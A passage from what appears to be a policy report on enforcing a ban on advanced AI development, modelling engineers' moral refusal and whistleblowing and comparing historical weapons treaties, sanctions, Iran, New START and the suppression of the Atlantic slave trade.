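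Algorithmic progress affects some methods much less. A registry can track each new chip from the factory however few chips a violation requires, and monitors inside a declared data centre work chip by chip. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. If the registry worked, inspectors would need to find only the chips already hidden when the agreement began, because no new ones could join them. An early start matters because every year without a registry adds chips that inspectors may later have to find, while better algorithms reduce the number a secret project needs.

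## When people refuse to build: norms that actors hold as their own

A secret project small enough to escape satellites and electricity meters still needs people willing to work on it. Some may refuse because they think the work is wrong, even if it pays well and nobody would ever find out. This refusal can enter the calculation as an internal cost, m, which differs from person to person. Building was worth 23 to the earlier company without enforcement, so for whoever makes its decisions:

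value of building = 23 − m

Anyone whose internal penalty for building, m, is above 23 refuses to build even if the chance of detection is zero. Only violators who get caught pay a fine, but everyone who breaks a norm they hold bears the internal penalty, including those who succeed. Kennard's argument that success voids the law therefore doesn't apply to this penalty. But m can be negative, as for a founder who feels a duty to build AI because it might cure diseases.

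### Fewer recruits and more informants

Suppose 2,000 people have the skills for a project's core work, and the project offers each of them 10 more than a lawful job would. If the extra pay they would need to overcome their own objections is spread evenly from 0 to 20, half of them would join. If a stronger norm widens that range to 0 to 100, only 200 would. A project that needs 200 people could still go ahead, but one that needs 500 would have to offer 25 more than a lawful job.

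Norms also make detection more likely. Suppose a team of 200 works for a year, and each member has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the project in any month. The chance that somebody reports it is 21 percent. If ten members come to think the work is wrong, and each of them has a one in 100 chance of reporting it in any month, the chance of a report rises to 76 percent. If the penalty is 40 and a report always leads to closure, the company in the earlier example would build in the first case but not in the second.

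People who refuse to join a project can't report on it from the inside, so a norm against joining also removes potential informants. But they can still report the offer. If 1,800 people turn the project down, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent. A careful recruiter would reduce this risk by approaching only people known to be sympathetic.

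### How norms spread and why people obey

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, others follow because they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The second stage rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and then some 48 countries adopted it in 20 years. Many norms never get that far. For example, a powerful international campaign against alcohol failed.

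A third of states would not be enough for AI if the United States and China stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its aim without it. The landmine ban spread without the United States, and it could still save lives in every country that joined. But one capable state could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal chain leading to that harm is short. The chain from a training run to a catastrophe is long, and experts dispute it.

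Norms can also restrain people who don't share the fear behind a law. *Obeying the Law in America* describes a 1990 study of everyday compliance in which people's moral views had the strongest influence on whether they obeyed. Legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed, came second, and the perceived risk of punishment came last. An engineer who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated might therefore still obey a ban that seemed legitimate. Tyler finds that fair procedures matter a great deal to legitimacy. In Chicago's traffic court, people were often angry when the judge dismissed their cases, because they had wanted a hearing.

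Tyler's ranking doesn't mean that AI law could do without penalties. Everyday offences offer small gains, and the people in such studies already live under working police and courts. Differences in the risk they perceive are weak evidence of what they would do if enforcement disappeared, or if the offence could make them billions.

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, combine morality, reputation and punishment in one model. In simplified form, a person refrains from an act when

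ve + y + h ≥ g

where g is the gain from the act, y the expected penalty and h the reputation at stake. The term ve is the person's own motivation, in which v varies between people and e depends partly on the harm to others. Suppose g is 10 and ve is spread evenly from 0 to 20. Half of people refrain with no penalty and no reputation at stake. An expected penalty of 2 raises the share to 60 percent, and a reputation worth 3 raises it further to 75 percent. In the full model, h depends on what others do. Social pressure is weakest when complying and violating are both common, so this is where penalties should do most of the work.

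A law can also change people's motivation by revealing what lawmakers know. If people are unsure how harmful an act is, a tough law suggests that it is very harmful and gives them more reason to refrain. But if they are unsure how many others comply, the same law suggests that many don't, and a softer one may work better. A severe AI law could have either effect on engineers. How a law is adopted also matters. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which penalties too mild to deter free-riding had no effect when imposed from outside, but raised compliance significantly when the participants had voted for them.

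### When a fine makes things worse

A penalty can also weaken the restraint it is meant to support. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. These averages come from the study's figures:

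| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now felt that they were paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, and the fine led them to believe that nothing worse than the fine would happen. Either explanation is consistent with lateness staying high after the fine ended.

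The result may not be typical. In later survey experiments about a similar day-care centre and about income tax, respondents said that fines would make them comply more, and their answers returned to the starting level once the fines ended. Survey answers may differ from behaviour, but one field study of ten centres is also weak evidence for a general rule. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. For AI, the danger is greatest with small penalties. A company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars could treat California's maximum of $1 million per violation as a fee, but could hardly treat the closure of its project that way.

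### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) argues that this explanation is wrong or incomplete, and that a norm against nuclear use also held states back. Tannenwald's later book of the same title examines four occasions when American leaders considered using the weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, which supports Tannenwald's argument, although North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies and the United States could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons.

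Surveys suggest that the public's attachment to the norm against using nuclear weapons is weak. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) found that Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these had a military advantage over conventional ones. Those who objected did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent for other states. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino about a hypothetical war with Iran, 60 percent of Americans approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

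*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presented 2,957 American adults with versions of that scenario in which expected American losses ranged from 100 to 40,000 soldiers and a nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Support for a strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save, but support for killing 2 million civilians was significant even when the expected loss was 100 soldiers. In American and Indian surveys described by Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use against targets that had no nuclear weapons, even when a foreign country carried it out.

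Other surveys find much stronger opposition. UMass Amherst reports that 83 percent of Americans think another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. According to War on the Rocks, the share of Americans who wished the United States had quickly used many more atomic bombs on Japan fell from 22.7 percent in 1945 to 2.9 percent in 2015. The share opposed to using any rose only from 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

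The simplest explanation for these results is that many people endorse the rule in general but abandon it when following it would mean enough deaths on their own side. In the earlier formula, their m is above zero but finite. That makes norms less reliable for restraining a president who thinks superintelligence would decide the future, though surveys of the public are only indirect evidence about presidents. But an engineer can expect only a tiny share of that prize, so a moderate m is more likely to be enough to make them refuse.

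### What AI researchers have refused to do

There is more evidence of concern among AI researchers than of refusal. Grace led a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many people evidently believe this and continue to work on AI. The employees who signed the 2026 open letter did not pledge to stop work.

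Some people have been willing to give up money or jobs on principle. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google withdrew its promise in February 2025.

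### Whether refusal leaves AI to the reckless

Maven illustrates the worry in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* that the least careful people will be the ones who defect from a pause. If a project is legal and well funded, a scrupulous engineer who resigns may change only who does the work. Under a ban, a replacement would risk prison, and the employer could not advertise the job.

The effect of refusal depends on the size of the team. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, credited about 200 people on the report for its V3 model in December 2024, while Google credited more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Such lists are only a rough guide to how many people are essential. In the earlier example of 2,000 suitable people, more than 90 percent would have to refuse before a team of 200 became impossible to staff, so a norm alone would rarely stop a project of that size.

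Refusal could still slow a project down. If talent and scruples are unrelated, a project that can recruit only the least scrupulous tenth of researchers can expect to get five of the best 50. Suppose this weaker team needs two years instead of one. At the lower reporting rate in the earlier example, the extra year raises the project's chance of exposure from 21 to 38 percent, just enough to make the earlier company give up.

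This advantage shrinks as AI systems take over more of the research, because a project then needs fewer people to agree. It may also be small for a government project, whose leaders can present the work as a patriotic duty and punish those who talk about it. A norm that spread only among American researchers would not restrain a Chinese project, and vice versa.

### Believing that AI cannot be stopped

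Some readers of impossibility arguments have objected that the belief that AI development cannot be stopped is self-reinforcing. Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests how this could happen. In it, a person's motivation to refuse a harmful act is v(γε + 1 − γ), where v is the strength of their moral motivation, ε is the harm the act does, and γ is how much the motivation depends on consequences. The rest of the motivation is a wish to do the right thing whatever the consequences. Suppose an engineer with a v of 15 and a γ of 0.8 could gain 10 by joining a project. If the engineer thinks joining adds a harm of 1, the motivation to refuse is 15, which is enough to outweigh the gain. If the engineer thinks somebody else would do the same work anyway, the added harm is 0, the motivation falls to 3, and the engineer joins.

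Expectations about colleagues can have a similar effect. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 200 would always refuse to build, 200 never would, and 600 would refuse only if they expected at least half of the others to. Then 200 refuse if everyone expects the race to continue, and 800 refuse if everyone expects restraint. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the small number of refusals today is weak evidence of how many people would refuse under an agreement.

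Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play, though the experiment did not test how they would respond to being told that a race was inevitable. People can also misjudge what others think. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which Saudi men underestimated how many of their peers approved of wives working outside the home. After learning the true figure, more of them let their own wives work. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers could correct similar mistakes, provided the organisers published discouraging results as well as encouraging ones.

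A change of belief alone would not make restraint possible. In the example, the 200 researchers who never refuse could staff a team the size of DeepSeek's, regardless of what everyone else expected. Stopping them would take detection or a shortage of chips.

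## Weapons that states renounced, limited or built in secret

For about a century, governments have tried to stop one another from building or keeping certain weapons. These cases differ in how strong detection, sanctions, verification and norms were, but no two cases differ in only one of these factors.

| Case | Reward | Detection | Sanctions | Verification | Norms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
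| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Security against a stronger neighbour | Early, through US intelligence and an informer | Threatened loss of US support | Partial | Weak among leaders | Both stopped |
| North Korea since 1985 | Survival of the regime | Early | Heavy, on a country already isolated | Inspections, with gaps, until 2002 | No visible effect | Built the bomb |
| Iran to late 2026 | Deterrence and survival | Good until June 2025, poor since | Trade sanctions, then air strikes | Once strong, now almost none | Religious ruling against the bomb, sincerity disputed | No known bomb |
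| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s to 1992 | A weapon its rival had given up | Suspicion from 1979, an insider's account in 1989 | Almost none | None | Publicly accepted, secretly ignored | Large secret programme |
| Chemical stockpiles since 1997 | Modest for modern armies | Good for declared stocks | Seldom tested | Inspectors | Old and strong | All declared stocks destroyed |
| Syria, 2013 to 2024 | Advantage in a civil war | Good after each attack | Credible in 2013, weak later | Inspectors, incomplete declarations | Ignored | Most stocks destroyed, attacks continued |
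| US and Russian warheads, 2023 to 2026 | Small | Satellites and spying | A matching build-up | Suspended | Probably minor | Limits roughly kept until they expired |

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In late 2026, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and Bell et al. (2023) count this among the achievements of American policy.

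Kennedy qualified his warning with "unless we are successful", so he was describing a world without effective intervention. The low number of nuclear-armed states today could mean that intervention worked, or that fewer governments wanted the bomb than Kennedy thought. Governments have considered or begun some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, so interest in the bomb was fairly common, at least for a while.

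South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. India's nuclear test in 1974 led American officials to look more closely at other countries' nuclear purchases, and they noticed that South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. They warned South Korea that the purchase was putting American loans and the alliance at risk. South Korea cancelled it in early 1976.

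Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American pressure stopped the work on plutonium in the late 1970s, but some of it resumed in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute responsible and a CIA informer, defected to the United States. Taiwan soon closed its research reactor under American pressure. It had ratified the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970. All but five of the treaty's members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Taiwan's leaders evidently did not hold the norm against building these weapons as their own, since the work continued after ratification.

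According to Brown University's profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller, both governments gave up because they did not want to damage their ties with the United States. These are strong cases for deterrence by threat, since both states had already started and faced a dangerous neighbour. But the United States could threaten to withdraw its protection only because it was protecting them, and that protection also made a bomb less necessary. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about states that have no protector.

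### Sanctions that deter without being used

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions against nuclear programmes have worked mainly as a threat. From the late 1970s, American laws made that threat credible, and states that depended on the United States mostly didn't start programmes. Those that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions seldom stopped them. Counting only the cases in which governments imposed sanctions therefore understates how well the policy worked.

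Suppose 30 governments want a bomb, and 24 of them depend on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions keeps 22 of those 24 from starting. Of the eight governments that do start, the two that depend on the United States give in to sanctions and the other six carry on. Sanctions appear to work in only 25 percent of cases (two of the eight governments that started), although the policy has stopped 80 percent of the governments that wanted a bomb (24 of 30).

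Miller found support for the argument in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions. Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after. If the numbers were 11 and two, and the second period ran to 2014, the rate fell from about one new programme every two years to one every 17. The likelihood of not starting a programme was also strongly correlated with dependence on the United States.

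The rival explanation is that most of these governments never wanted the bomb. If 20 of the 22 that held back in the example had no interest in one, there would still have been eight programmes and two successes, but the policy would have stopped only four governments out of ten. Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that very few leaders have wanted nuclear weapons strongly enough to decide to build them. The timing of the decline and its link with dependence support Miller's explanation. But exporters of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their controls at about the same time, more states joined the NPT, and dependent states often had American protection. The evidence supports some deterrent effect but does not show how large it was.

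The effect of the NPT is even harder to isolate. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted the bomb, never joined. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this self-selection by using governments' records of joining other treaties to estimate their preferences. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In CSIS's summary of the case for the treaty, inspections make cheating riskier by exposing it, and domestic politics adds pressure to comply.

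A government can have private reasons for wanting a bomb that its record on other treaties doesn't reveal, so the correction may be incomplete. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that studies have reached varied results and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all. Almost every state now belongs to the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

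Nuclear power stations provide better evidence that knowing how to build a weapon doesn't mean a state will build one. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) finds that a civilian programme increases a state's technical capacity, but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Miller attributes the last two effects largely to deliberate policy.

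The threat also depends on what else the enforcing state wants. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme, but restored it in 1981 to get help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, by which time Pakistan could probably build a bomb.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had carried out five more tests by 2017.

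The main problem was that other governments lacked a response that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb, rather than that they detected the cheating too late. They had strong evidence of it 14 years before the first nuclear test. A military strike risked the shelling of Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Trade sanctions had limited force because North Korea traded little, and mostly with China, which didn't want its neighbour to collapse. It is hard to say which of these obstacles mattered most.

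*From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) concludes that nearly three decades of sanctions on North Korea had some limited success when combined with economic and political incentives. The 1994 freeze held for about eight years, longer than most proposed AI pauses would last. But Donald Trump's meetings with Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019 neither halted nor slowed the nuclear programme, according to Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021).

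### Iran in late 2026

*The Second Imposed War* (Zimmt, 2025) says that just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran could have enriched its uranium to weapons grade in less than two weeks. Its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not ordered this, apparently because he feared the consequences. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says that inspectors would have detected a move to weapons grade. Iran would then have needed months to build even a crude device, and a year or more to build a warhead that a missile could carry. These later steps would have been harder to detect, but they would have given other states time to respond. For more than a year Iran had stayed close to a bomb without building one, which is at least consistent with deterrence.

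On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Israel attacked the next day and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei, the Iranian leader who had held back from building a bomb.

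The strikes also ended most verification. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons and potentially enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified it since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter inspectors checked only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

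Diplomacy has not recovered the lost information. A June 2026 memorandum between the two governments called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The 60-day deadline for a final deal passed without one, The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reported. In November Iran ruled out sending the uranium abroad, although talks continued. It also told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

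Iran is therefore a test of military force, with a mixed result. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, the Arms Control Association judges that the strikes set the programme back but could not remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. Nobody can yet say whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely, because they reduced Iran's capacity but probably gave it more reason to want a bomb and a better chance of building one unobserved.

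Force can also weaken deterrence if a state expects punishment whatever it does. If building a bomb brings a 90 percent chance of attack, holding back lowers the risk by 90 percentage points when it removes the threat entirely, but by only 40 when it still leaves a 50 percent chance of attack. Years before the strikes, CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their programmes. *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (Bunn, 2026) recounts that Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections under a 2015 deal. Trump withdrew from the deal during his first term.

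### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and possession of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks without inspections. American officials thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Both countries signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union soon enlarged its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

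In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved the meat explanation in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

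This case is a warning against relying on informers, because so many people kept the secret. If the workforce averaged 20,000 from 1973 until Pasechnik defected, there was one such disclosure in almost four million person-months. Earlier examples in this report used a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 that a given worker would report in a given month. Soviet workers couldn't easily leave the country or talk to journalists, and many knew only a small part of the programme, so the rate might be much higher in an open society.

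The Soviet programme is the clearest case of cheating on a ban that had no verification, but the lack of inspectors doesn't fully explain it. The United States was under the same treaty and, as far as anyone has shown, kept no comparable programme. The two governments differed in how much they valued the weapons and in what they believed about each other. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

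Inspectors with enough power can find a biological weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors much wider access than states usually accept. They discovered that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological weapons. But this took the inspectors four years, and they had such wide access only because Iraq had lost the war.

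### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) observe. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023, when the United States finished, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes that they had declared. The United States and Russia missed their deadlines by years, but both completed the destruction.

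The closest historical comparison of similar bans with and without verification is between the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The chemical ban has the better record, but inspectors are only part of the reason. Modern armies have masks and protective suits, which make chemical weapons less useful against them, and many of the old shells were leaking. The chemical convention also came after the Cold War, when Russia wanted Western money and goodwill. The two kinds of weapons differ in military value, which makes any comparison uncertain, especially since Soviet leaders seem to have valued biological weapons more highly than American leaders did.

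Comparing how Russia treated the two weapons removes some of these differences. Russia let inspectors watch it destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between 2002 and 2017, but it never opened its military biological laboratories. Britain and the United States had negotiated visits to biological sites in 1992, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Outsiders therefore know what happened to the declared chemical stocks but still don't know what became of all the biological work. This doesn't prove that inspections caused the destruction, because a government with something to hide is more likely to refuse them.

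Even good inspections of declared stocks can miss small hidden ones. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, and Russia denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

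#### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Two years of condemnation had not made the Syrian government give up chemical weapons, but a credible threat of American strikes did. Within weeks, under a plan negotiated by Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. By mid-2014 foreign ships had removed the last of the declared chemicals.

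Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States struck a Syrian airbase that month. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the attack, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States struck Syria again, with Britain and France, after an attack on Douma in April 2018. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government promised to help inspectors search for what remained. The inspectors suspected there were more than 100 sites to examine.

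Inspectors and investigators found violations in Syria, but a powerful ally prevented a collective response, and the strikes that followed were brief. The government's incentives had also changed. In 2013 it could give up most of its arsenal to avoid an attack that might have helped its enemies win. Later it could use small amounts of chlorine or sarin to drive fighters and civilians out of towns, and it was prepared to accept the consequences. Long-standing and widespread revulsion against chemical weapons did not stop a government fighting for survival from using them.

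### American and Russian limits after New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, with inspections and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. After that, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, the limits were little more than good-faith commitments.

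Even so, Russia largely kept to New START's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the State Department's finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but the department also had "high confidence" that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits. This is evidence against the view of one critic of American policy, reported by RFE/RL, that meaningful arms control cannot exist without verification.

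Even without inspections, each country could still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, though not the warheads on each missile. Extra warheads would also have gained Russia little, because each country could already destroy the other and could match a large increase by deploying warheads it had in storage. New START after 2023 is therefore a case of limits without inspections in which cheating offered little reward and a rival could reverse its effects.

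New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year without verification. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*) but later rejected it (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August.

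The United States and Russia can both add stored warheads to existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began expanding its arsenal first, as Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports. On November 19 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

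## Profitable trades and technologies that were banned or slowed

The weapons that states renounced rarely made anyone money, but the trades in slaves, alcohol and chemicals were profitable. Governments that banned them had to deal with thousands of private sellers as well as with each other. A ban suppresses an activity if people nearly stop it while it would still be profitable, and delays it if people only take it up later or more slowly.

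| Case | Reward | Detection | Sanctions | Verification | Norms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade, 1807–67 | Large, growing with demand for sugar | Naval patrols | Seized ships, force against importing states | Search treaties with gaps | Strong in Britain, weak among buyers | Suppressed after 60 years |
| Alcohol in the US, 1920–33 | Large and steady | Few agents, many bribed | Light until 1929 | Permits for legal alcohol, often abused | Divided | Reduced, then legal again |
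| CFCs since 1987 | Small once substitutes existed | Air samples | Threatened trade ban, arrests in China | Countries' own reports, checked against the air | Secondary | Mostly suppressed, one large violation ended |
| Gene-edited babies and human clones | Fame, a small market so far | Journalists | Prison | None between states | Strong among scientists | Three known edited children, no confirmed clone |
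| Solar geoengineering | Vast for the world, smaller for any one country | Easy at full scale | Almost none | None | Strong among scientists, weakening | Delayed |
| Nuclear power in some countries | Cheaper energy, cleaner air | Easy | Refused licences | Safety regulators | Vary by country | Slowed or banned |
| Human challenge trials | Vast for the public, small for companies | Easy | Refused approval, lost reputation | Ethics boards | Strong | Rare, delayed in the pandemic |

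### The Atlantic slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent 60 years trying to make other countries stop too. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that this cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives, most to disease.

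The naval, legal and diplomatic costs of policing the ban came to 0.05 percent of Britain's national income, less than a thirtieth of the total cost. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, including the slave trade itself (0.55 percent) and exports to its own West Indian colonies (0.54 percent). These larger figures are less certain because they depend on estimates of how much trade Britain would otherwise have had.

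In the 35 years after Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 percent in competing slave economies. Opponents of a unilateral AI moratorium predict this kind of loss and infer that no state would accept it. Britain accepted it for decades, though its navy was so dominant that the loss didn't threaten its survival.

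The Royal Navy's patrols against the slave trade achieved little for a long time. Slavers shipped an average of 52,500 people a year between 1811 and 1850, compared with about 77,000 a year in the 1790s. International law barred the navy from searching a foreign merchant ship unless that ship's government had agreed, so slavers switched to the flag of a country that had not agreed, often the United States. Some treaties also prevented the navy from seizing a ship that was obviously fitted out for slaves but had none on board.

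To suppress the slave trade, Britain kept fewer than ten ships on the African coast before 1835 and about 30 from 1844. Yet by the late 1840s the trade had grown to more than 78,000 people a year, close to its highest level. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this largely to Britain's 1846 decision to abolish the tariffs that had favoured sugar from its own colonies. British consumers got cheaper sugar, and planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to grow it.

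Seizures work poorly while demand lasts. Suppose a voyage costs a slaver 100 and brings in 200 if it succeeds, and the slaver loses everything if the ship is seized. The trade is profitable until the navy stops half the voyages. If scarcity or a sugar boom raises the takings to 400, it is profitable until the navy stops three quarters of them. Patrols that reduce supply also raise the price, and therefore the profit on voyages that get through.

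The Atlantic slave trade ended when Britain pressured the governments of the importing countries, which could police their own ports and buyers. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil began to enforce its own ban that year. The United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, and Cuba banned further imports in 1867, also under British coercion. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80 percent of the trade's elimination. The rest came from independent French and American decisions.

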